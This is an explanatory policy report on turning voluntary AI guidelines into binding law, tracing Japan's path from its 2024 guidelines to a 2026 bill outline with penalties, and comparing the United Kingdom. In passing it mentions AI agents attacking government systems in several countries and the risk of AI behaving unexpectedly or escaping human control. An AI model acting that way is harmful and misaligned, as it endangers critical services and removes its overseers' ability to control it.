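# Moving from voluntary AI guidelines to binding law after a serious incident

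## What it means to move from guidelines to law after an incident

Governments can manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by passing laws, or by publishing guidelines that companies are free to ignore. Several governments have started with guidelines and said that laws may follow if companies do not cooperate or if something goes badly wrong. Japan is now taking that later step. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the country's AI Promotion Act of 2025, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

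Starting with voluntary guidelines is appealing because a government does not have to write detailed rules for a technology it barely understands, and companies have a reason to behave well in the meantime. Whether this works depends on what a general promise to legislate if something goes badly wrong leaves open: what counts as going badly wrong, who decides and how quickly, and what the law then requires.

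### Soft law, hard law and what lies between

Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that a state can enforce, for example with fines or court orders. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that carry no legal penalty for breaking them. *Soft law 2.0* reports that researchers at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, over 94% of them from 2015 or later. Governments had started only about a third of the programmes.

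Binding rules remain the exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no leading AI developer, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union (EU), and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

The difference between hard and soft law is a matter of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as obligations that are precise, legally binding and backed by a third party with delegated authority, such as a court. Law becomes softer as any of these features weakens. On this view, a statute that only requires companies to "endeavour to cooperate" is still rather soft, so a country that passes an AI law may still be relying on soft law.

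Co-regulation combines the two. The law sets the duty, and industry or an expert body helps write the detail. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003) described it as a legislative act that entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or trade associations, with meeting its objectives. Under *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), which covers broadcasting and video platforms, co-regulation should let the state intervene if the scheme misses its objectives. Japanese officials raised a similar possibility for high-risk AI in the AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on how Japan might regulate AI. A statute would set the basic duties on risk and disclosure, and a specialist body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute would work out the detail with industry.

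Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have relied instead on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, as Schwab and colleagues report, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A fixed threshold can become outdated, and the AI Strategy Team warned in 2024 that a model's size might stop being a reliable guide to its performance.

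### The parts of an escalation route

An escalation route is a stated path by which hard law may replace soft law or back it up. It has five parts:

- the guidance that companies should follow in the meantime;
- the trigger, which is the event or finding that starts the move to law;
- the body that decides whether the trigger has occurred and how to respond;
- the binding measure that follows;
- the time allowed.

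Article 56(9) of the European Union's *AI Act*, as adopted in 2024, is a real example of a provision for moving from guidance to law. The guidance is a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models. If the code cannot be finalised by 2 August 2025, or the EU's AI Office judges it inadequate, the European Commission "may" issue common rules through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation that needs no new statute. The provision is weak on timing because it sets a deadline for the code but none for the Commission's response. Neither trigger involves an accident. The Act already imposes the underlying duties on providers, and the Commission's power concerns how they must meet them.

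If the trigger is an accident, someone has to define which accidents count. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold for a serious incident set by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It excludes near misses, which could have caused such harm but did not. Other definitions are much wider. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes harms that have only been alleged. A clause that refers to "a serious AI incident" without defining it leaves room for dispute about whether one has happened.

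### Four ways to promise a law

Suppose a government publishes a guideline asking developers of frontier models to test each model before release for its ability to help attackers break into computer systems. One developer skips the test. Criminals use its model to shut down a hospital network for four days, and patients die. Any of the four invented clauses below could have accompanied the guideline.

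| Form | Invented clause | After the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Political statement | "If a serious incident shows that developers are not following this guideline, the government will consider legislation." | Nobody has a legal duty to do anything. Ministers may draft a bill or let the matter drop. |
| Review clause | "Within six months of a serious incident, the minister shall review this guideline, publish the findings and take any measures the minister finds necessary." | The minister must review and publish, and may lawfully conclude that nothing needs to change. |
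| Reserve power | "After a serious incident, the minister may by order make the testing duty binding, with fines of up to 2% of turnover." | The minister can bind developers within weeks, without a new statute, and can also decline to. |
| Automatic trigger | "Ninety days after the incident board certifies a serious incident, the testing duty becomes binding, with fines of up to 2% of turnover." | Once the board certifies the attack, the duty takes effect on day 90 unless parliament intervenes. |

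A government can issue the political statement in a press release. The other three are binding only if a statute backs them, so the government has to legislate before the incident, when public pressure for law is probably weakest.

A firmer clause does not guarantee a faster law. Public anger can push a bill through parliament even when the clause is only a vague statement, and a minister can leave a reserve power unused for years. The automatic trigger only shifts discretion to the board that certifies incidents, and developers will have a strong incentive to persuade that board that the hospital's outdated software was the real cause.

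The automatic trigger also fixes the remedy before anyone has seen the failure. This does no damage in the example, because the developer skipped a test and the new law requires it. But if the developer had run the test, the model had passed, and the attack had happened anyway, the guideline itself would have been inadequate, and the clause would make a useless test compulsory. A minister with a reserve power to write new rules could require a better test instead.

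All four clauses may also affect companies before any incident, by making law a credible prospect. Economists have built formal models of this kind of regulatory threat. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created their own rating system to keep government out of their sector. EU legislators likewise called a "legislative backstop" important to the success of codes of conduct in the 2018 directive.

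### Laws that follow incidents and laws that incidents cause

Now suppose parliament passes a testing law fourteen months after the hospital attack. Three different histories could lie behind it.

The attack may have caused the law, meaning that without the attack parliament would have passed no such law, or a much later or weaker one. Evidence for this would include the lack of a bill before the attack, legislators who changed their position afterwards, and legal duties that address the failure that investigators found. A similar country that had no attack and passed no law would strengthen the case.

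Alternatively, the law may have followed the attack without being caused by it. Officials had already drafted it, perhaps to meet a treaty deadline, and ministers simply cited the attack in their speeches. Dated drafts and legislative timetables are the best evidence of whether this happened. If the text and the schedule barely changed after the attack, the attack had little effect. If the text stayed the same but the vote came a year earlier, the attack changed only the timing.

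Parliament may instead have acted because voluntary cooperation had failed. Surveys might have shown that half of developers never ran the test, or a regulator might have recorded that developers refused to hand over information. Such failures can lead to legislation without an accident. Under the 2003 agreement, the European Commission was to consider proposing legislation if companies failed to observe their voluntary codes. Strong evidence for this explanation would be a record of non-compliance that predates the attack and that officials cited when they proposed the law.

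Real cases mix these explanations, because an accident often exposes non-compliance that nobody had measured. The Jiji Press report on Japan's bill mentions weak state powers and a rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks as background but names no incident, so it would be a mistake to classify the bill as "law after a disaster".

### Whether to wait

The main argument over escalation routes is older than modern AI. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects well enough to know what to regulate. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is so embedded in the economy that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism*, 2018).

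People who favour waiting stress the risks of legislating too soon. The AI Strategy Team listed several of their reasons in 2024: legislation lags behind the technology, detailed rules of conduct can obstruct innovation, compliance costs can make companies timid, and it is difficult to enforce rules against foreign developers who ignore them. A bad rule may also outlive the conditions that prompted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

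The second half of the dilemma is a reason not to wait. If an incident is the trigger, somebody has to suffer it first. Meanwhile, companies build products on the technology, customers come to depend on it, and both acquire an interest in keeping the rules as they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same assessment, went further, warning that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence served to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

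Regulators have sometimes escaped the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how industrial countries let millions of polluting cars onto the road and later cleaned them up with considerable success, partly because regulators understood the pollutants well even when the engines were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power instead became safe through layers of redundant safeguards in a fairly small number of facilities. The same article lists technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hard cases, a description that fits frontier AI closely. According to the article, catching up late, as regulators did with cars, works only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

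An escalation route is meant to let a government wait for more knowledge without losing the ability to control the technology. How much control it preserves depends on its form. A reserve power enacted early preserves some, because opponents can no longer block the statute, although they can still lobby the minister. A political statement preserves almost none. No clause produces knowledge by itself. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, which suggests that a duty to report incidents may need to be binding from the start, even where everything else is voluntary.

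### Four tests of success

The first test is whether the guidance changed what companies do. Published promises are weak evidence that it did. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, but a company can publish a framework without following it, or follow it for reasons unrelated to any government guideline. Legal surveys cannot settle this either. Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts require but did not observe what companies did.

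The next question is whether the trigger fired when it should have. If it never fires, the guidance may have prevented serious incidents, or nobody may have detected them. Harm can also build up across related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and Schwab and colleagues report that the regimes they studied lack a way to add these incidents up.

The third test is whether law followed in time, meaning before the next comparable harm and, for frontier AI, also before the models have changed so much that the rule no longer fits them. The delay should be measured from the incident to the day the duties take effect, which may be long after parliament votes.

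The last test, and the hardest to apply, is whether the law reduced harm. Serious incidents are rare and their number would fluctuate even without a law, so a year without one after the hospital attack would prove very little. Better evidence would be a fall in a more frequent event that leads to the same harm, such as the release of untested models, together with a comparison to countries that kept their guidelines voluntary.

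## Japan: from the 2024 guidelines to the 2026 draft bill

Japan published voluntary guidelines for AI companies in April 2024 and passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025. In November 2026 it outlined a bill that would let the state punish companies that disobey its orders. At each stage officials wrote down when they thought binding rules would be justified, so readers can check how closely the government followed its own reasoning and whether an incident contributed to the outcome.

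### The guidelines and the 2024 paper

In April 2024, two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover every company that develops, provides or uses AI. The AI Strategy Team's May 2024 paper described the guidelines as "goal-based". They set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and leave companies to decide how to meet them. Companies that handle advanced systems have extra guidance from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 while it chaired the G7. The ministries planned to keep updating the text.

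Critics told the government that voluntary discipline might not reduce the risks enough, and that fair competition might require regulation. So from November 2023, while the ministries were still drafting the guidelines, officials studied how to get companies to follow them.

The resulting paper kept soft law as the default. The team wanted to use it as far as possible, and to consider hard law for high-risk uses of AI and for AI that could lead to crime or violations of rights. Its suggestions depended on a company's role and on how much damage its AI could do:

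- Developers of low-risk AI should stay outside regulation, because many of them are start-ups or researchers.
- Low-risk providers and users should follow the guidelines.
- High-risk providers and users, such as makers of medical devices and self-driving cars, should answer to the laws that already govern their industries.
- For developers of high-risk AI, such as large foundation models, the government could consider whether it needed a statute to supplement the guidelines.

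Only the suggestion about high-risk developers pointed towards a new AI law. It was a non-binding proposal to consider whether to legislate if risk reached a certain level.

The team discussed accidents in a different part of the paper, on AI that criminals are likely to misuse. If misuse caused harm, or seemed likely to, the team wanted the government to investigate where necessary, publish the results and warn the public. It noted that some people wanted stronger measures, including orders to fix the problem and publication of the company's name. The team based its proposal on Japan's system for security flaws in ordinary software, in which a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, investigates and publishes countermeasures. It did not propose new legislation in response to an incident.

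### The 2025 interim report

In July 2024 the government set up a study group to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. The group met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organisations. Its conclusions were published in February 2025 in the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). The report recommended that, as a general rule, the government should respect companies' autonomy and use legal regulation only where it could not expect voluntary effort to deal with the problem.

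Under that rule, a government could legislate without an accident if companies were plainly not doing enough. A disaster might not be enough to justify a law if careful companies could not have prevented it, because voluntary effort would not necessarily have failed. But officials can apply the rule only if they know what companies are doing, and guidelines do not require anyone to tell them.

The interim report recommended an option between guidelines and penalties: a statute that sets out duties without penalties, so that the state could ask companies for information. The Council and Study Group acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but shared the Strategy Team's concern that legislation is slow and could hold back the industry. They argued that writing duties into law can discipline companies in Japan and abroad to some extent, even without penalties.

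The report also covered serious incidents. If AI used in Japan caused a serious problem, such as a violation of people's rights, or officials detected that one was likely, the government should establish the facts, give guidance or advice where needed, and inform the public. The report did not define a serious incident. Officials were to judge whether one had happened based on the cases and knowledge they had built up.

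Elsewhere the report came closer to describing an escalation route. Ministries would keep relying on existing laws and guidelines for risks to life, critical services and national security. If new risks emerged that these could not handle, the government should consider revising the rules or creating new ones. This was a political statement in the sense of the earlier hospital example. Before acting on it, officials would have to decide both that a risk was new and that existing law could not deal with it.

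The report listed the main risks of AI alongside the Japanese laws that applied to them. It listed defamation and fraud laws for deepfakes and the Penal Code for computer viruses, but "none" for the risk that humans lose control of a future AI with human-level abilities. Officials knew about this gap, which the 2026 bill would partly address, and chose to leave it open.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

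The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The official reasons for the Act were that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people were worried about its risks. Most of the Act is about promoting AI. It creates a headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister, and requires a national AI plan.

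Three provisions matter for the move to binding law. The descriptions below are based on *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), an account of the review by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, and on a summary of the Act in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025).

| Provision | When it applies | What follows | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | At all times | Businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local government measures | None |
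| Article 16 | At all times for general research; for case analysis, after improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights or interests | The state gathers information, analyses cases and takes "necessary measures" such as guidance and advice | None |
| Supplementary Article 2 | When the government reviews the Act in light of international trends and social and economic change | The government takes "required measures" if it finds them necessary | Not applicable |

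None of these provisions is an automatic incident trigger. Article 16 comes closest because part of it depends on harm, but harm leads only to an analysis, followed by guidance or advice. The article also allows "necessary measures," which may sound open-ended, but the Act has no penalty to enforce them. Supplementary Article 2 is a weak review clause because it doesn't mention incidents and lets the government alone decide whether anything has to change.

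If the hospital attack from the earlier example had happened in Japan in early 2026, officials could have asked the developer why it skipped the test, advised it to run the test next time and told the public what they knew. The developer could have declined to answer. The government could then have started a review of the Act, a power it already had before the attack.

### What happened when officials used Article 16

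The government did investigate under Article 16, but "some businesses" did not cooperate, according to the 18 November outline by the working group that drew up the 2026 reform. Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out that the working group named neither the businesses nor the inquiries.

This is the most important evidence in the Japanese case, though it is limited. It shows that at least some voluntary cooperation failed, but not how many companies refused, how important the missing information was, or whether the companies had a defensible reason, such as protecting trade secrets. One refusal by a leading frontier developer would matter much more than ten by small companies building chatbots for shops. The government could settle this by publishing a list of its Article 16 inquiries with the response rate for each, even without naming companies.

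The refusals are still evidence against the theory behind the Act. The 2025 interim report predicted that writing duties into a statute would have some effect even without penalties. Article 7 did write a duty to cooperate into the statute, and at least some companies refused anyway.

Members of the working group saw other weaknesses too. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, one view at the first meeting was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another was that it was unclear whether the state could ask for reports when harm was only likely, because Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed. Members also noted that industry laws govern AI close to the point of use, and that no rules applied while companies were developing models or experimenting on them.

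### From review to outline in a month

The formal review moved quickly. On 26 October 2026, the government's expert panel on AI strategy heard plans for a working group on the legal system (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示*, 2026). The same meeting discussed how AI should transform public services and industry by 2030, and officials presented figures showing that only 8.9% of the health and care sector used generative AI. The government's main policy was still to promote AI, and it was adding safety law to that policy.

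George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. Its members include academics, lawyers, an AI company's chief executive and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. According to the group's founding document, the review was a response to growing concern that highly capable AI could endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour.

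At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that debating whether regulation should be stricter or looser was no longer adequate. Members disagreed about how far to go. Some warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and others feared that companies would become timid if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. Several ideas, including emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, went beyond the later outline. The group also discussed models whose weights anyone can download and whose developer may be unknown.

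Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would revise its AI law and related rules. Two days later the working group held its second meeting, heard from six companies and received a first draft from officials. The draft divided AI into four categories by capability and type of risk. It described a strong need for hard law in only one of them, highly capable AI with specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the rest.

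The officials also distinguished companies that provide AI as a service from the people and companies that use it. They argued that criminal law and industry regulation already deal with much of what users do, but that no existing law dealt properly with providers. The draft therefore gave priority to providers and proposed a safety duty, reports to the state, and powers to make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

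Around the same time, ITHome, a Chinese technology site, relayed a Kyodo News report that the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year. The report said ministers wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem after it occurs. This fits the complaint that under Article 16 the state could question companies but could not act if they ignored the questions.

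The working group produced its outline at its third meeting, held by circulating papers on 18 November, three weeks after the first. The speed suggests that officials knew roughly what they wanted before the group began, although they may also have been drafting under pressure. Dated internal drafts would show which explanation is right.

### How the proposed system would work

The outline of 18 November begins by ruling out most forms of AI regulation. The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting it. Hard law would apply only to unknown risks that existing law cannot handle and to areas where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a realistic prospect. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account of the outline, the system would work in this order:

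1. **Coverage.** The law would apply to companies that provide AI services capable of playing a central part in causing very serious harm, if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent.
2. **Safety duty.** These companies would have to take measures to protect against the risks of their AI.
3. **Reports.** They would have to tell the government when serious harm occurs. The government could also demand reports from them.
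4. **Recommendations.** The government could recommend particular safety measures to a company.
5. **Orders.** It could order a company to take them.
6. **Penalties.** A company could face punishment for breaching its reporting duties or an order.

The risks are serious disruptions to society caused by misuse of AI for cyberattacks, misuse for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover copyright, discrimination and most other AI problems. The group also proposed considering an exemption for services that are low-risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

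Nobody has yet said how capable an AI must be for the law to apply. Officials showed the group the computation thresholds in European and Californian law, but members objected that the computation needed for a given capability will keep falling, and said that measured abilities should count as well. Measuring abilities would track the danger more closely, but companies would find the results harder to predict, and the outline calls for clear criteria that let companies know whether they have legal duties.

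The law would cover foreign companies on the same terms as Japanese ones. The working group wrote that it should apply to them "as a matter of course" if their services have enough users in Japan. The 2025 interim report had noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in the country, and suggested dealing with them through their Japanese branches or representatives. That should work for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sent evidence or representatives to the working group. This approach would be much harder to use with a company that has no office, staff or assets in Japan.

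Many Japanese businesses build products on somebody else's model. The working group thought that the upstream provider should take the safety measures, and that the government should be cautious about imposing the same duties on a company that merely incorporates AI already made safe under the law. This is sensible when the upstream provider is a known company. But if a business downloads an open-weight model from an unknown developer, the state may have no upstream provider to regulate. This problem came up at the first meeting, and the outline's division of duties does not solve it.

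#### Indirect penalties

The working group rejected direct penalties for acts or omissions in the research, development or use of AI. It preferred "indirect" penalties for companies that fail to comply when the government requests a report or recommends a measure.

Under the draft bill, the developer that skipped its test before the hospital attack would have broken the law if the test counted as a necessary safety measure, but it would not be fined for that. It would have to report the attack and answer the government's questions. Officials could recommend that it test its models, and then order it to. It could be punished under the new law only if it refused to comply at some point in this process, although existing criminal and civil law would still apply to the attack.

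A company that cooperates fully could therefore fail badly once without any penalty under the bill. The bill would be much better at making companies answer questions after an incident than at deterring one. This may be reasonable where nobody knows exactly what safe conduct looks like, because companies would not be punished for breaking a standard the government has not yet worked out, but it is a poor approach where the first failure could be catastrophic.

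The outline is unclear about when a company could first be penalized. Its explanation refers to penalties for ignoring a recommendation, but its list of legal provisions mentions penalties only for breaching a reporting duty or an order. A company that ignores a recommendation might therefore be penalized immediately, or only after it breaches an order. The list also suggests that a company could be penalized for failing to report serious harm even if the government has not asked it for information. The wording of the bill will have to settle both points.

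The duty to report without being asked applies when serious harm occurs, which seems to leave out near misses. But the working group considered it essential that the state can gather information quickly when serious harm is likely, so officials could presumably demand a report on a near miss if they first heard of it from someone else.

#### The AI Safety Institute

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute already evaluates the safety of AI models, and the outline would expand its role by law, though how far is undecided. It could help define which models are capable enough to fall under the law, examine incident reports, or advise on which safety measures the government should order. In 2024 the AI Strategy Team had warned that opaque technology might leave regulators dependent on the companies they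 supervise, and wanted a public body with its own specialists to reduce that risk. Such expertise matters more when the government can issue orders, because officials who cannot judge a company's technical explanation cannot easily tell it what to change.

### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the second meeting were NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI. Nihon Jiji Shimbun described the submissions from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models.

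Anthropic wanted the most from the law. It told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested that binding duties could include reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted a single model evaluation and a single report to satisfy several countries, and reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any Japanese duty.

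Google urged the government to avoid a "rigid approach" and any duties that apply before a company releases a model. It said any required incident reports should fit into Japan's existing system for cyber incidents and be limited to cases such as those that caused serious damage in Japan. That limit would exclude near misses, as well as failures abroad that could easily happen in Japan. SB Intuitions, more worried about confidentiality, asked the government to demand only the information it needs and to avoid overburdening companies that have to hand over trade secrets.

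The companies also disagreed about who the rules should cover. Anthropic wanted them to cover only frontier developers. Google wanted safety standards to apply to every company, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it publishes its model's weights. SB Intuitions feared that companies protecting users in Japan would bear the whole cost if services run from abroad escaped the rules. Each position would suit the company that took it. A Japanese developer gains if its foreign rivals face the same duties, and a large company can more easily afford universal standards than a start-up can. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that a rule would reduce harm, though their arguments may still be right.

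The outline adopted much of what they wanted. The working group promised to align the rules with foreign law, protect confidential information, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. It agreed with Anthropic that the duties should apply only to highly capable AI, and did not adopt Google's proposal to apply safety standards to all companies.

### The bill outline of 27 November

On 27 November the government presented the outline of the bill. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious AI incidents. The state could make recommendations, issue orders, and punish companies that disobey the orders. Kyodo's report, relayed in ITHome's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), described a similar package and gave more emphasis to the threat of AI escaping human control.

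The government intends to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, but has given no date. Until the bill takes effect, companies have only the duties in the 2025 Act, which carry no penalties.

The size of the penalties is uncertain. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a small technology site, Faisal (2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The working group's outline of 18 November did not set the type of penalties or their maximum, and the Jiji Press report on the bill outline gives no figures. Until the government or a major news organisation confirms them, Faisal's numbers are best treated as provisional.

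If they are correct, the fine would be small by international standards. The comparison that officials gave the working group lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros under the EU's AI Act, and civil penalties of up to $1 million under Californian law. A fine of 100 million yen would not be expensive for a developer that can afford to train a frontier model. The threat of prison might do more to deter managers in Japan, and the threat of losing Japanese customers and government contracts might do more still.

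### Did an incident cause the bill?

The published record does not support calling the Japanese bill "incident-triggered". The Jiji Press report and the working group's founding document and outline all describe growing dangers, but none mentions a particular accident. Ministers may have had an unmentioned event in mind, but there is no public sign of one.

Growing AI capability explains more of the move toward binding law. The working group limited the bill to risks that had become especially prominent since the 2025 Act, and made a model's abilities one of the main conditions for coverage. It wrote that concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected AI behaviour had increased since the start of 2026. A government that responds to capability can act before anyone is harmed, but it needs convincing evidence of what models can do.

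Foreign law probably made the decision easier. The outline cites existing duties in California and the EU, and Japanese officials could reasonably assume that global companies would find it cheap to comply with similar rules in Japan. But the EU's AI Act had been in force for nine months when Japan passed a law with no penalties, so the European example alone cannot explain why Japan changed course in 2026.

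Some companies' refusal to cooperate best explains why the bill has penalties and why they take the form they do. These companies refused the state's requests for information under Article 16, and the proposed penalties apply to companies that refuse to report or disobey instructions. This close match suggests that officials designed the penalties in response to the refusals. The refusals also met the test from the 2025 interim report, because the government had found something it could no longer expect companies to do voluntarily. If every company had cooperated, Japan might still have proposed a safety duty, because officials thought existing law did not deal properly with AI providers, but it would have had a much weaker case for penalties.

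Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that the working group's review follows the review clause in supplementary Article 2, which let the government act on changing circumstances without proving that an accident had occurred. The clause did not require the review or set its date, so a less worried cabinet could have left the Act unchanged.

Japan reached a bill outline about 18 months after it passed the original Act. Whether this was fast enough depends on when the duties take effect and how much models improve before then. Incidents would play a larger part under the new law than they did in its creation. Companies would have to report serious harm, and the government could respond with binding orders without going back to the Diet.

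### Compliance culture and public trust

A common argument for starting with guidelines is that companies in a high-trust society follow official advice without the threat of a fine. In 2025, the AI Strategy Council and Study Group made the related argument that Japanese companies generally take legal compliance seriously, so a new regulation could make them hesitate to develop or launch products even where the law allows it. In a fast-moving field, this caution could damage Japan's competitiveness.

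The argument gives a reason to think that hard law has greater drawbacks in Japan than elsewhere, but it does not establish that soft law works there. A company can be extremely careful about statutes and still treat guidelines as optional. A better test would be to count how many companies followed the AI Guidelines for Business. The interim report does not include such a count, but it cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy PwC in which fewer Japanese than American companies were taking steps to govern AI risk. The survey predates the guidelines, so it cannot show whether they helped, but it gives little reason to think that Japanese companies were managing the risks well without being told to.

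The Japanese public was not especially trusting either. In a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, which the interim report cites, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe, the lowest share of any country. About 77% thought AI needed regulation, which was close to the average. In a separate survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and AI-related crime, the most popular option.

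People who want regulation in general may still dislike a particular law, but these surveys weaken the claim that Japanese society preferred soft law. They also complicate the government's case for promotion. If people avoid AI because they do not trust the rules around it, binding rules could increase its use. The AI Strategy Team acknowledged this possibility in 2024.

The argument from trust is also weaker for frontier AI. Even if Japanese companies follow official advice unusually well, many of the most important providers are foreign and developed their compliance habits elsewhere. The working group has not said whether the companies that refused to cooperate under Article 16 were Japanese or foreign. Refusals by Japanese companies would be evidence against the claim that they follow official advice, while foreign refusals would leave that claim intact but largely irrelevant to the models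 that worry the government most.

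## Other governments that paired voluntary rules with a prospect of law

Japan outlined its draft bill about two and a half years after publishing its guidelines, and nobody has publicly linked the bill to a particular accident. The United Kingdom, Australia, India, the United States and the European Union also combined voluntary rules with some prospect of law. None of them made an accident the official trigger. Australia is the only case in which a single AI incident clearly contributed to a plan for binding rules, and its government had dropped an earlier plan about six months before the incident.

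### The United Kingdom: a promised bill that never appeared

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. It asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields but gave the principles no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after an initial period and "when parliamentary time allows". They would drop this plan if monitoring showed the principles worked without the duty.

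This made law the expected outcome unless the voluntary approach succeeded, whereas most governments wait for something to fail before they legislate. But even if Parliament had passed the duty, it would have applied only to regulators and given AI developers no new obligations of their own.

Ministers turned to the developers in February 2024, in the UK government's *A pro innovation approach to AI regulation government response*. They wrote that AI would ultimately require "legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". But before legislating, they would have to conclude that:

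- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Even if a disaster satisfied the first condition, ministers could still do nothing, for example because they had not yet found a good remedy. The government alone also decided whether each of the five conditions was met. Companies can learn from the list why a government might decline to legislate, but little about what would make it act.

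Ministers had some reason to be patient at the time, because all seven frontier companies they had asked to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 did so. But the same document warned that commercial incentives might not match the public good and that voluntary rules would be harder to run if more companies built highly capable models.

The Labour Party went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, made a softer commitment to seek appropriate legislation, and no bill followed. By March 2025, *United Kingdom* (2025), a review of the country's AI policy by the law firm Ashurst, described a preference for "a light legislative touch".

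Pressure to legislate returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents from American companies attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Labour's party conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary infrastructure and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. A technology lawyer told Breese that the minister was overstating the law, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil claims. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training models in Britain would do little about models that companies train in California and sell to British customers.

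The tone changed days later, when Narayan promised in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he announced that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. These might cover near-miss reporting and the risk of losing control of AI. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, and secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

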